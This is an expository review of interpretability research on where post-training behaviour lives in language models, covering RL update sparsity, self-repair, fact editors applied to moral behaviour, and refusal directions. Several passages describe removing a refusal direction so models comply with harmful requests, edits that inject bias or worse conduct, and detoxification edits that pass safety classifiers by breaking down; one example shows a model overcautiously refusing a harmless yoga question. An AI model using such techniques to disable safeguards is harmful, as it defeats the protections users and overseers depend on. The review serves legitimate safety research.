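Post-training sets much of a model's default behavior, so comparing the weights before and after it could help locate that behavior. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for ten models and seven training algorithms. The paper counts preference training as reinforcement learning (RL), including DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse replies. RL in this broad sense left 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights effectively unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example replies, left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

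The weights that RL changed were spread across the whole network. Nearly every matrix in every layer had a similar share of them, except the normalization weights, which hardly changed. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the training with all the other weights frozen, they got almost the same model. Two runs with different random seeds shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance. RL seems to change so few weights mainly because it trains the model on text it was already likely to write. Even supervised fine-tuning left about 90% of the weights unchanged when the examples were selected from the model's own answers.

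The number of weights that count as changed depends heavily on the threshold. Mukherjee and colleagues ignored differences of up to 0.00001. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) calls a fixed cutoff unreliable, because the 16-bit format that stores the weights is coarser for large numbers than for small ones. Using a test that accounts for this, it found that RL left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left at most about 19% unchanged. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports that about 98% of weights changed in every post-trained version of Qwen3-14B it examined, including the one trained with RL. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found that RL changed no weights, but it counted a weight as changed only if it moved by more than 1% of the typical spread of weights in its matrix.

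Rounding explains much of the disagreement. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of weights receive a training signal at each RL step, yet about 99% are unchanged after rounding to 16 bits. A change survives rounding only if it exceeds roughly 1/256 of the weight. A weight of 0.02 would have to move by about 0.00008, while a typical step is around 0.000003. A full-precision copy of the weights keeps these small changes, which can add up over many steps. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) also argues that an update that looks sparse in 16 bits can be nearly dense before rounding.

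Such small changes can have large effects because they are well coordinated. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) compares how much an update shifts a model's next-token predictions with how much a random weight change of the same size shifts them.

| Training stage | Size of change, relative to the weights | Effect compared with a random change |
|---|---|---|
| Stretch of pretraining | about 0.37 | about 1 times |
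| Supervised fine-tuning | about 0.15 | about 5 times |
| RL with checkable answers | 0.0005–0.0015 | about 400–1,500 times |
| DPO | 0.0001–0.001 | about 400–23,000 times |

Shiromani then kept the size and place of every weight change but chose at random whether each was an increase or a decrease. For the post-training stages, the resulting updates had at most about four times the effect of a random change. Most of the original effect therefore comes from many weights moving in a particular combination, which is good evidence that post-training works in a distributed way.

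The combination may still be simple. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the update to almost every matrix had nearly full rank, so it could not be written exactly as a few patterns of change. But rank is the number of patterns, regardless of their size. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) cites a finding that keeping only one pattern per matrix, a rank-one approximation, preserves most of the gain from RL.

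Training also may not need to change the particular weights it changes. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) trained 20 different random subsets, each containing 1% of a small Qwen model's weights. Nearly all of them matched or beat training the whole model on math and sorting tasks, although any two subsets shared almost no weights. Training only the first or last layer worked less well than training a random subset, so it may help to spread the trainable weights throughout the network.

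Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, found that the choice of weights does matter. Before training, they measured how sensitive the model's replies are to each weight w, using its Fisher information, F = E[(∂ log p / ∂w)²], where p is the probability of a reply that the model itself generated. They prove that the expected training signal for a weight is at most √F times a factor that depends on the training method, so insensitive weights receive little signal. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model learning math, training only the most sensitive 0.1% of weights recovered 85% of the full improvement and did much better than training random subsets of the same size.

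The two results may be partly compatible, because Adewuyi and colleagues raised the learning rate a hundredfold or more when training their subsets of weights, which could let almost any subset learn the task. Both groups trained models on tasks with checkable answers, so neither result directly concerns tone.

The larger problem with this fourth reason is that it applies at least as much to facts. Models learn most of their facts in pretraining, which moves the weights hundreds of times further than DPO does, yet researchers can still trace some facts to a band of layers. So a computation can be localized even if the update that produced it was spread out.

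A better test is to transfer activations or weights from a few layers of the post-trained model to the original one and see whether the behavior transfers too. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) did this with activations in Llama-3.2-1B and found that the middle layers determined whether the model favored the replies people preferred. Its LASSO regression also identified only a few layers as important, but this evidence is weaker because LASSO tends to pick one of several similar predictors, and neighboring layers are very similar. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) transferred weights instead and found that refusal transferred mostly with the MLPs, though the effects of separate blocks weren't additive.

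*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that alignment is localized. In its experiments, training only middle layers outperformed a standard method by up to 10.2% on a set of math problems. But the paper uses "localized" loosely, since the middle region it describes runs from 20% to 80% of the way through the network.

### One direction, many writers

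Behavior can lie along one direction and still come from many layers, because the residual stream is a sum. If component i writes the vector cᵢ, the total amount along a unit direction r is:

r·x = r·c₁ + r·c₂ + … + r·cₙ

Suppose a model has 32 layers, each with an attention block and an MLP, and each of these 64 components adds 0.0625 along a direction that makes replies curt. If the original token vector has nothing along that direction, the total is 4. Removing one component lowers the total to about 3.94, too small a change to notice in the reply, while removing the direction from the final sum eliminates all 4. One researcher could therefore correctly report that a single direction carries curtness, and another that no single component matters.

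Model components contribute unevenly to refusal. In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026), attention blocks made the largest individual contributions to a refusal direction, while MLPs made smaller ones across many layers and a few wrote in the opposite direction. Larger models may also depend less on any one component. In all four same-generation model pairs compared in *How Alignment Routes* (2026), the strongest effect of a single attention head was weaker in the larger model. Some models may not have a compact refusal direction at all. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found no single direction that accounted for refusal in GPT-OSS-20B.

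### Compensation

A natural way to test whether a component matters is to remove it and see what changes. The test can fail because later components partly make up for the loss, an effect called self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) described this in factual recall, where disabling one attention layer caused another to compensate.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for individual attention heads on ordinary text. They first calculate a head's direct effect, which is how much its output adds to the logit of the correct next token. A logit is the score that the model converts into a probability. They then replace the head's output with its output on unrelated text and see how far the logit really falls:

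self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Across a million tokens of text in Pythia-1B, many heads showed some self-repair. It was usually incomplete and varied so much from token to token that removing a head sometimes improved the prediction. Perhaps 30% of it came from normalization rather than from other components compensating. The model divides the final vector by a measure of its length, so removing part of the vector scales up the rest.

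In a well-studied case, self-repair hides almost the whole effect of removing the main attention heads behind a behavior. GPT-2 Small completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and three attention heads are mainly responsible for writing that name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the 2.57-logit lead of "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28, because eight backup heads take over. Removing the main and backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

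The effect extends beyond the smallest models. In GPT-2 XL, *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) measured 0.97 logits of repair after removing ten heads. Other heads and MLPs supplied 0.51 logits of that repair.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that removing a component can have a smaller effect than expected even if no other component takes over its role. Suppose one component adds 5 to an answer's score and a later one subtracts 40% of whatever the first one adds. Together they add 3. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 3 instead of 5, and it looks as if another component made up the other 2.

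To test this, they weakened and then reversed the signal in important neurons in steps while four models classified statements as true or false. The later components mostly responded linearly over the range of normal activations, whereas a backup that switched on only when needed would have done nothing at first and then responded suddenly. Of the 81 components tested, 52 were counterweights with this linear response. So were seven of the ten testable heads in GPT-2 Small's name-completion circuit. Gong and colleagues describe backups in that circuit as inactive until the main heads are gone, which conflicts with this result, and the disagreement is unresolved.

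On either account, removing one component understates what it normally does. But these experiments involve facts, names and next-word prediction, so they don't show that behavior is harder to localize. For compensation to explain such a difference, it would have to be stronger for behavior than for facts, and some evidence suggests it is weak for refusal. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes training several independent refusal mechanisms into a model because existing ones can depend on a single point of failure.

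### Judging a whole text

Localization works best with a measure that can detect small changes. Causal tracing can detect a shift of a few percentage points in the right answer's probability because researchers can read that probability directly from the model. A judge who labels whole replies "curt" or "not curt" will miss most small effects. If about half the replies are curt and removing a component changes that share by two points, a researcher would need roughly 5,000 replies with the component and 5,000 without it for the difference to reach two standard errors, and would have to repeat this for every component.

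Measuring a behavior by the probabilities of prewritten answers, rather than by judging the text a model writes, may give a different result. Wang and Veitch found that the attention heads chosen by the truthfulness method were slightly better than random ones at changing the probabilities of prewritten answers, but no better at making the model write truthful answers. A model can assign a true statement a higher probability than a false one and still write neither, because both are improbable. The difficulty of judging whole texts would matter much less if the two measures consistently identified the same components.

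### What the best edit at a random place can do

Wang and Veitch's experiment matters most for claims that infer a location from a successful edit. The original truthfulness method trained a classifier on each of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B, chose the 16 heads that best separated true from false answers, and added a vector to their outputs. The same activations determined both the choice of heads and the vectors, so the edit was likely to suit those heads better than others. Wang and Veitch therefore wanted to compare the best possible edit at each location.

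They treated this as a training problem, using pairs of truthful and untruthful answers from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong. For each pair, training minimizes:

[log(p(true)/p₀(true)) − log(p(false)/p₀(false)) − 1/(2τ)]²

Here p₀ is the original model's probability for an answer, p is the edited model's, and τ sets how far the edit should favor the truthful answer. With τ = 0.1, the target is to multiply the odds of the truthful answer over the false one by e⁵, or about 148.

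The edit itself adds the following to the residual stream at each layer:

(a·o) × Σ W_h b_h

The vector o contains the outputs of all the heads in the layer, and W_h is head h's output matrix. Training determines a, which sets the strength of the edit for the current text, and b_h, which sets what the edit adds through head h. To confine the edit to certain heads, Wang and Veitch set b_h to zero for all the others.

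With these optimized edits, the 16 chosen heads did no better than random ones. Editing any one of five heads worked about as well as training every layer, but none of those five had scored highly on the original classifier. So even a tiny edit with a nearly ideal effect can't show that the behavior is located where the edit was made.

The edit is less local than it sounds because it can read from every head in the layer, even though it writes only through the chosen ones. A random head may therefore just output information that other heads supply. The experiment also covers only one behavior in one 7-billion-parameter model. Still, the finding fits other evidence, including Hase and colleagues' result for facts and work showing that random subsets of weights can learn math. For refusal, *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) found that the same direction worked about equally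 well at two different sites.

Some work on weight editing now includes a control for this. *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) compares its edits with random edits of the same size. This is a useful start, but an untuned random edit is much easier to outperform than the best edit at a randomly chosen location.

### Are the tools too coarse?

Perhaps behaviors look diffuse only because researchers remove whole heads or layers and use measures that miss indirect effects. Ahmad and colleagues provide the best evidence for this. They examined individual neurons and found that one neuron in Llama-3-8B, and two in each of three other models, accounted for 53% to 57% of the models' preference for the correct verdict on true and false statements. An experiment on whole layers could easily have made the same judgment look widely distributed.

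Common measures miss some components that affect a model's behavior. Agarwal and colleagues found late attention heads in Gemma that had no direct effect on the model's preference for a plus or minus sign, yet removing them changed that preference because they acted through later MLPs. Gong and colleagues prove that testing components one at a time in the intact model can't always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. They remove the main heads first and then look for components that have become more important. This method ranked a known backup above an unrelated head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model.

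Finer tools don't always make a behavior look more compact. When Gong and colleagues added the heads they found with their method to the incomplete name-completion circuit, a measure of its incompleteness fell from 0.47 to 0.24, so the fuller account involves more heads. The true-or-false task avoids most of the difficulties that tone presents, because it has a single answer token and an exact score, yet nearly half the effect still came from outside the one or two main neurons. The argument that behaviors only look spread out because the tools are coarse would be much stronger if someone found a handful of neurons that controlled the tone of whole replies across many kinds of prompt, and showed that equally well-tuned edits to random neurons did not.

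## What happens when fact editors are used on behavior?

A fact editor can change a behavior if someone first rewrites the behavior as a fact. The model then nearly always gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit. The effect on other prompts depends on the editor. Edits made with ROME mostly fail when the same question is reworded, while edits made with some forms of fine-tuning generalize well but may also change answers that should stay the same.

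### Writing a behavior as a fact

Fact editors expect a subject, a relation and an object. In *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025) edit an action by using a situation as the subject and what the model would do in it as the object. They edit a judgment by using an action as the subject and a verdict on it as the object. In *CounterMoral*, Ripa and Davies (2026) edit judgments the same way, replacing the usual verdict with an odd one, much as CounterFact replaces true facts with false ones.

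| Kind of edit | Subject | Relation | Object before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | a company | has as its chief executive | old name → new name |
| Action | discussing group project contributions | how the model would behave | exaggerates its own part → gives credit to teammates |
| Judgment | cheating on an exam | illustrates | dishonesty → creativity |

The situations in the original datasets are a sentence or more long, which doesn't suit an editor that works at the last token of a subject. Huang, Tan and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 shorten each one to a brief phrase and write a question containing that exact phrase, such as "How would you behave when discussing group project contributions?"

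This compression can remove important details. In one scenario, a doctor must decide whether to end the life of a terminally ill patient who can no longer speak, and the family has asked the doctor to end the patient's suffering. The short version includes the doctor, the request and the patient's condition, but not the family or the suffering.

A bigger loss is the range of situations the behavior should cover. A model that gives credit to teammates could be honest about everything, honest about schoolwork, or simply generous, and one prompt with one answer doesn't specify which of these the developer wants. The target string also specifies only one wording when many replies would be equally good. And the object is only what the model says it would do when asked, which may differ from what it does when carrying out a task.

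Personal preferences can fit badly into the subject and target that a fact editor needs. *Towards Effective Model Editing for LLM Personalization* (Huang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) adapts a dataset in which a user with a severe peanut allergy asks for authentic Thai restaurants. The edit's subject is "restaurants" and its target is "peanut-free". A good reply would warn the user that Thai cooking often uses peanuts, and the same caution should apply when the user asks for a cookie recipe, which doesn't involve restaurants.

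### Early attempts on personality and toxicity

*Editing Personality For Large Language Models* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) defines each edit as a topic paired with a personality trait. After an edit for neuroticism on the band Coldplay, for example, the model should give an anxious or gloomy opinion of the band. Its opinions on all other topics are supposed to stay the same. The paper's dataset, PersonalityEdit, covers 2,000 topics and three traits: extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Limiting each edit to one topic makes specificity easy to define, but making a model anxious only about Coldplay hardly changes its personality.

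Mao and colleagues tested two editors that must be trained before use. MEND uses a helper network to turn one example into a weight edit, and SERAC leaves the weights alone and sends relevant questions to a small extra model. On Llama-2-7B-chat, both did better than prompting when scored by the probability the model gave to prewritten opinions. But the model couldn't write fluent text at all with SERAC, and often couldn't with MEND. Even after MEND's incoherent replies were discarded, a classifier found the intended trait in only 29.8% of the rest, slightly less than random guessing among three traits would give. A plain prompt reached 68.5%, and in-context editing, which puts the new information in the prompt, reached 72.0%. However, prompting disturbed opinions on other topics far more than MEND did.

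*Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models* (2025), a later paper that uses the same dataset, evaluates the replies the model generates. It counts an edit as successful if a classifier finds the target trait in the reply, and also has GPT-4 rate how well the reply fits adjectives associated with that trait.

Fact editors can use a subject such as "Space Needle" to locate an edit, but a harmful request that draws a toxic reply contains no such subject. *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (2024) introduced DINM, a method that locates the edit by context instead. DINM compares the model's internal representations for safe and unsafe text to choose a layer, then trains that layer toward the safe reply. It needs only one example, plus an ordinary factual question and answer to help protect unrelated knowledge.

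DINM's results look less impressive when someone reads the edited models' replies. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that many edited models had stopped giving unsafe answers because they had broken down. Some repeated a word such as "Car", which a safety classifier accepts because it contains nothing harmful. Stronger edits produced fewer unsafe replies but more repetition. Edits also worked less well when they targeted several unsafe behaviors together, and they worked across languages only for certain combinations of model and method.

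Both cases are worse than the usual gap between a test and real use, because a broken model can pass a test for the absence of something, such as toxicity. A broken model would at least fail a test of a fact edit, since it wouldn't produce the right name.

### Rewording the situation

Ripa and Davies tested five methods on GPT-2 XL with 1,200 judgments, 300 from each of four ethical theories. They counted an answer as right only if the new judgment was the model's top prediction. ROME scored 1.00 on the original prompts. When they reworded the relation but kept the action, so that "cheating demonstrates" became "cheating showcases", it scored 0.79. When they reworded the action itself, for example as "committing academic dishonesty", it scored 0.27. LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added alongside them, scored 0.93 on reworded relations and 0.86 on reworded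 actions.

They suggest that LoRA's lead could mean moral reasoning is more widely distributed over the network than facts are. But they also offer a simpler explanation for ROME's failure, which is that rewording the action removes the subject the edit was built on. A company keeps its name in almost any paraphrase, so the key that ROME relies on stays similar. Because a situation has no name, describing it differently in effect gives ROME a new subject. ROME's low score is therefore better evidence of a bad fit between the editor and the task than of where a model stores moral reasoning.

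The work on personalization supports this reading, because ROME also failed on users' favorite foods, which are about as close to facts as preferences can be. Huang, Cui and colleagues edited in preferences such as a love of ice cream, then asked about them directly ("What's my food preference?"), in reworded form ("What kind of food do I like best?") and indirectly ("What should I have for dessert tonight?"). The table gives the range of accuracy across four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each tested on 100 preferences.

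| Method | Direct question | Reworded | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98–100% | 1–26% | 1–4% |
| GRACE | 88–100% | 0–2% | 1–5% |
| LoRA | 100% | 43–99% | 21–90% |
| Masked fine-tuning | 100% | 94–100% | 65–95% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 36–62% | 39–55% | 36–49% |
| In-context editing | 10–74% | 47–80% | 1–5% |

GRACE keeps a lookup table of edits beside the model and applies one when an input is close enough to a stored input. Masked fine-tuning trains the model only on the words of the target answer, and constrained fine-tuning limits how far the weights can move.

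Masked fine-tuning appears to be the best method here, and at 0.2 seconds per edit it was also about nine times faster than ROME. But these three questions can't show whether the model learned the user's preference or just learned to mention ice cream. A model that answered "ice cream" to every question about the user would score 100% in all three columns. The side-effect tests, where scores barely changed, don't rule this out either, because they cover general knowledge, math and logical inference. A better test would ask about the user's job or pet and check that the answer didn't mention ice cream.

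Constrained fine-tuning may have made the target more likely everywhere. In three of the four models, it did about as well on indirect questions as on direct ones, as we would expect from such an edit. Fine-tuning a single layer had the same drawback in Meng and colleagues' tests on facts.

Huang, Cui and colleagues also tried to widen the edits by replacing each subject and target with a cluster of up to nine near-synonyms, such as "hobby", "pastime" and "leisure activity". This improved accuracy on reworded and indirect questions, with most of the gain coming from the first three synonyms. The method is reasonable for a concept like "hobby", but nobody can list all the ways to describe every situation in which a chatbot should be less curt.

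The edits' one advantage over a prompt is that they last. When unrelated exchanges came before the test question, edited models kept taking the user's preference into account for ten turns, while models given the preference in a prompt did so less than 20% of the time by the eighth turn. The prompts may have been weak, though. In the 100-preference test, one model answered as few as 10% of direct questions correctly with the preference in its prompt, and a well-designed prompt should do much better.

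### Editing moral behavior

The most ambitious attempt to treat behavior as a fact is BehaviorBench, the benchmark that Huang, Tan and colleagues assembled from existing datasets. It has 1,001 scenarios in three tiers:

- Tier 1, moral sensitivity, tests whether a model recognizes everyday social norms.
- Tier 2, moral judgment, uses cases with a fairly clear answer, including short ethical scenarios and scenes from text-based games.
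- Tier 3, moral agency, consists of dilemmas in which the right action is disputed.

The model has to say what it would do in only 201 of the scenarios. In the other 800, it judges an action that the text describes, so most of the benchmark concerns moral opinions rather than behavior in the ordinary sense. Each dilemma in the third tier also has to have one side labeled as good. In the case of the terminally ill patient, refusing euthanasia is labeled good and performing it bad. Many people would disagree, so an edit toward "benevolence" on this scenario pushes the model toward one side of an unresolved debate.

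The main experiments compare ROME, masked fine-tuning and in-context editing. On open models, ROME and masked fine-tuning were consistently the most effective of the three, whether the edit pushed toward better or worse conduct. The effectiveness of in-context editing varied much more. In further tests, MEMIT, LoRA and GRACE were generally about as effective as the main methods. Actions were no harder to edit than judgments.

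Efficacy here means giving the target answer in the edited scenario, and that success may not carry over to other wordings. In the personalization results, GRACE also scored 88% to 100% on direct questions about preferences, but almost zero when the questions were reworded.

Huang, Tan and colleagues could test only in-context editing on proprietary models, because outsiders can't access the weights. The models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025, accepted edits toward good conduct far more readily than edits toward bad conduct. Newer models and those trained to reason, such as OpenAI's o3, resisted harmful edits better than GPT-4o did. Since an in-context edit is just an instruction in the prompt, this result shows which instructions a model will follow but doesn't show where its behavior is stored.

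### Generalization or a failure of specificity?

Huang, Tan and colleagues then asked whether changing a model's answer in one scenario changes its answers in others. They made a single edit and measured moral accuracy, the share of answers that match the benchmark's labels, over whole datasets. One harmful edit could lower moral accuracy well beyond the scenario it targeted. ROME and masked fine-tuning had larger effects than in-context editing. Edits to actions had effects similar to those of edits to judgments.

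They present this as a strength of the method, since it allows "more extensive shifts in an agent's global moral alignment". Their own definition of a good edit points the other way. It requires the edited model f* to match the original model f on everything outside the edit's scope:

f*(x) = f(x) for every x outside the edited set

By this standard, the wider shift is a failure of specificity. A developer who edits one scenario hoping to make a model more honest in general would call the same shift generalization. The tuple contains a situation and an answer but not the intended scope of the edit, so it can't be used to decide which description is right.

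Still, if an edit had taught the model a disposition, its answers to rewordings of the edited question should change first. ROME does poorly on those rewordings in the tests of moral judgments and preferences, yet it is among the best methods at shifting moral accuracy across unrelated scenarios. These results come from separate experiments, although the preference tests and BehaviorBench share several models. Together they make it doubtful that ROME instills anything like a moral outlook.

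The shift might instead be a bias toward one answer. Most BehaviorBench questions ask for a verdict, and the datasets contain equal numbers of each label. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 verdicts right, and an edit then makes it answer "acceptable" to everything. Its accuracy falls to 50%, although it has only learned to repeat a word and has not learned a new value. ROME could plausibly have this effect, because questions in the same format may have similar keys and would then receive part of the same correction. Reporting accuracy separately for each label would expose such a bias. A fall far below 50% would be evidence against this explanation, because the model would have to be choosing the wrong answer case by case.

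The project page for *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* also describes an earlier project by some of the same researchers, *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, which gives better evidence that an edit's effects can spread. It used ROME to insert one biased sentence about gender into Llama-3-8B. Measured bias then rose for gender and for most other categories, including race, religion and sexual orientation. The edit evidently changed something these categories share. It may have changed a general attitude, or weakened the post-training that normally suppresses biased answers of every kind. Ordinary fine-tuning on narrow bad behavior can also lead to broader bad behavior, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

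A rise in moral accuracy after one benevolent edit would be strong evidence of generalization, and more convincing than a drop in accuracy. A model that is broken or repeats a single verdict is unlikely to become more accurate on balanced questions. The main charts of moral accuracy in the 2026 conference version of *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* cover only harmful edits. Until someone shows such a rise, the wider shift is better described as a failure of specificity.

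The tests of general ability don't help decide between these explanations, because a model can do arithmetic as well as before and still become ruder, more evasive or more likely to refuse harmless requests. After ROME, masked fine-tuning or in-context editing, none of Llama-3-8B's scores on four tests of knowledge and reasoning moved by more than 1.2 percentage points. Two of the baselines look mislabeled, since the model supposedly answered 99.6% of grade-school math problems and 62.2% of yes-or-no questions correctly, while the personalization paper reports nearly the reverse. Swapping the labels wouldn't change the conclusion that these abilities survived.

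### The scoring habits of nine experts

Unlike a single moral verdict, a habit of judgment has to work on material the model hasn't seen. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to instill such a habit with AlphaEdit, which confines each edit to directions that existing knowledge barely uses. Nine experts had scored business proposals based on patents for qualities such as technical validity, market size and innovativeness. The researchers edited Llama-3.1-8B to score proposals as a particular expert would, basing each edit on a few of that expert's scores and a description of the expert's background.

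Overall, the share of scores that exactly matched the expert's rose from 17.9% to 27.9%, and the share that missed by two points or more fell from 54.3% to 41.6%. For individual experts, LoRA was sometimes far better and otherwise about the same.

| Expert | Unedited model | Examples in the prompt | LoRA | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8% | 41.8% | 34.2% | 33.8% |
| B | 23.2% | 43.5% | 43.5% | 31.9% |
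| C | 2.3% | 10.9% | 29.1% | 23.3% |
| D | 9.4% | 30.4% | 45.9% | 20.3% |
| E | 17.5% | 22.8% | 21.5% | 22.8% |
| F | 15.3% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 28.2% |
| G | 15.0% | 19.1% | 31.0% | 31.7% |
| H | 14.4% | 30.3% | 32.8% | 34.4% |
| I | 14.3% | 22.5% | 33.7% | 38.6% |

The simple averages are 16.1% for the unedited model, 27.1% with examples in the prompt, 33.3% for LoRA and 29.4% for AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit beat LoRA for five experts, but never by more than five points. LoRA's largest lead was almost 26 points, for expert D.

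The small differences probably mean nothing. For expert C, the scores correspond to 1 and 10 correct answers out of 43 for the unedited model and AlphaEdit, and to 6 and 16 out of 55 for prompting and LoRA. It therefore seems that the methods were tested on different numbers of items, and with sets this small, a gap of two or three points is only an item or two. Expert D's gap is too large to dismiss this way.

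Lin and colleagues conclude that editing is enough when an expert's scoring is already close to the model's, and that fine-tuning is needed when their scoring differs widely. Their table supports this only loosely. AlphaEdit brought no improvement for expert A, whom the unedited model matched best, but improved results by about 21 points for expert C, whom the unedited model matched worst.

The edits may have taught the model little more than which scores an expert tends to give. Before editing, the model matched the experts on innovativeness only 1.2% of the time, which is worse than guessing on any ordinary rating scale, so its scores must have been systematically too high or too low. Shifting them all would improve accuracy without teaching the model how the experts judge. The gains fit this explanation fairly well. The first edit raised average accuracy from 16.1% to 21.7%, the best average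 was 25.4% after six edits, and further edits brought no steady improvement. Lin and colleagues don't include a model that always gives each expert's most common score, which would be a useful comparison.

Accuracy rose by 26 points for technical validity and 21 for market size, but by only about one to eight for the other four qualities. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to how much of the answer a reader can find in the proposal itself. That explanation makes sense for technical validity but is less convincing for market size, which they elsewhere list among the qualities that often depend on outside knowledge.

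When Lin and colleagues added the experts' own accounts of their scoring criteria to the edits, accuracy fell for seven of the nine experts, by as much as 13 points for expert G. Adding the experts' reasoning about sample proposals as well still left accuracy lower for seven of the nine than with background alone. The experts may not know exactly how they score, or they may have rationalized their scores afterward, since they filled in the questionnaire after the original scoring. AlphaEdit may also be unable to turn a paragraph of criteria into a rule that the model applies, because a fact editor stores an answer under a key, while a criterion is an instruction for working out many different answers.

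Some of the failure comes from the experts' own inconsistency. When experts rescored some of the proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of their scores were unchanged, so even a model that copied an expert's first scores perfectly would often disagree with the second ones. For expert I, AlphaEdit's 38.6% may be close to the best anyone could expect. But every revised score had moved by exactly one point, so inconsistency can explain many of the model's one-point errors but not the 41.6% of its scores that were still off by two or more after editing.

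## Where in the network is refusal produced?

In the open chat models studied most closely, refusal seems to arise in two steps. Attention blocks bring information about a harmful request to the last tokens before the reply, and MLPs turn that information into a refusal. Both steps involve many layers. Researchers disagree about how many components matter and how deep in the network those components are, largely because their studies measure different things.

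Refusal should be one of the easier behaviors to trace. The first few words of a reply usually show whether the model will comply, so researchers can look at the tokens just before the reply, much as they look at the last token of the subject when tracing a fact.

### One direction or several?

Most later work starts from an experiment in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues. They compared average activations on harmful and harmless instructions in 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and found a single direction in each model that controlled refusal. Removing it largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B responded to a request for the physical benefits of yoga with a refusal that described yoga as potentially dangerous.

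"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" removed the refusal direction from every layer at once, so the experiment doesn't show where the refusal signal arises. The direction also didn't fully account for refusal. In Llama-2 chat models, removing it had far less effect when the standard system prompt, which contains safety guidelines, was present.

Removing the direction in one place can increase refusals, so the direction doesn't work like a simple switch. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson removed it from OLMo-3-7B after a single layer. Refusals of 100 harmful requests rose from 62 to 78, because 33 requests went from compliance to refusal and 17 went from refusal to compliance.

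Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, challenged the idea of a single direction. Instead of averaging activations, they trained directions to control refusal, and they found whole cones of them. A cone contains every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below zero and at least one above it,

where the b's are perpendicular directions of length 1. If b₁ and b₂ both control refusal and span such a cone, then so does 0.6b₁ + 0.8b₂. Cones of up to five dimensions turned up in all the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested, the largest of which had 14 billion parameters. The directions in a cone became less reliable as its dimension grew, especially in the smaller models.

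Perpendicular directions are a problem for the single-direction account. Suppose refusal depended only on the component of the activation x along one direction r. Removing another unit vector b would change that component to

r·x − (r·b)(b·x).

Wollschläger and colleagues found directions perpendicular to the refusal direction that still affected refusal. This is surprising because removing a perpendicular direction leaves the activation's component along the refusal direction unchanged, so it shouldn't affect refusal.

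But the formula holds only within one layer, and later layers can mix the two directions. When the researchers removed either of two perpendicular directions, the other also became weaker in later layers, so one may have worked through the other. They therefore looked for directions where removing one leaves the other's strength unchanged at every layer, and found several. Each new one had a weaker effect than the last, but removing several together had a stronger effect than removing one.

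A trained edit can change a behavior through parts of the network that the model doesn't normally use for it, as Wang and Veitch showed for truthfulness. Wollschläger and colleagues partly answer this objection by showing that the wording of a prompt can also suppress one of their independent directions, so ordinary input can affect it. However, they trained every direction toward the same target replies, which they acknowledge may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

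Different refusal directions may still act through the same mechanism. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) obtained refusal vectors in three ways for two small models. The vectors were not very similar (cosines between 0.10 and 0.42), but the connections through which they acted overlapped by roughly 90% or more, and the connections found for one vector also worked for the others.

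In the three models that Cheng and colleagues traced, which have 2 to 8 billion parameters, about a tenth of the connections after the steered layer carried 85% of the steering effect. In the two smaller models, a random set of connections twice that size carried less than 10%. Freezing the attention patterns reduced the effect by only about 9%, so the refusal signal mostly changes what attention heads copy and has little influence on which tokens they copy from. These findings fit an account in which several distinguishable signals feed one shared path to refusal, and a single direction captures much of their combined effect.

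### Tracing the direction back to its sources

Every block adds to the residual stream, so researchers can look for the blocks that supply the refusal direction. Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues did this for four models with about 2 to 24 billion parameters in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (October 2026).

They first found the layer where removing the direction had the strongest effect. Then they removed it instead from the outputs of individual attention blocks and MLPs in the earlier layers. They started with all of these components and repeatedly dropped the one that mattered least from the set, stopping when dropping another would have noticeably weakened the effect.

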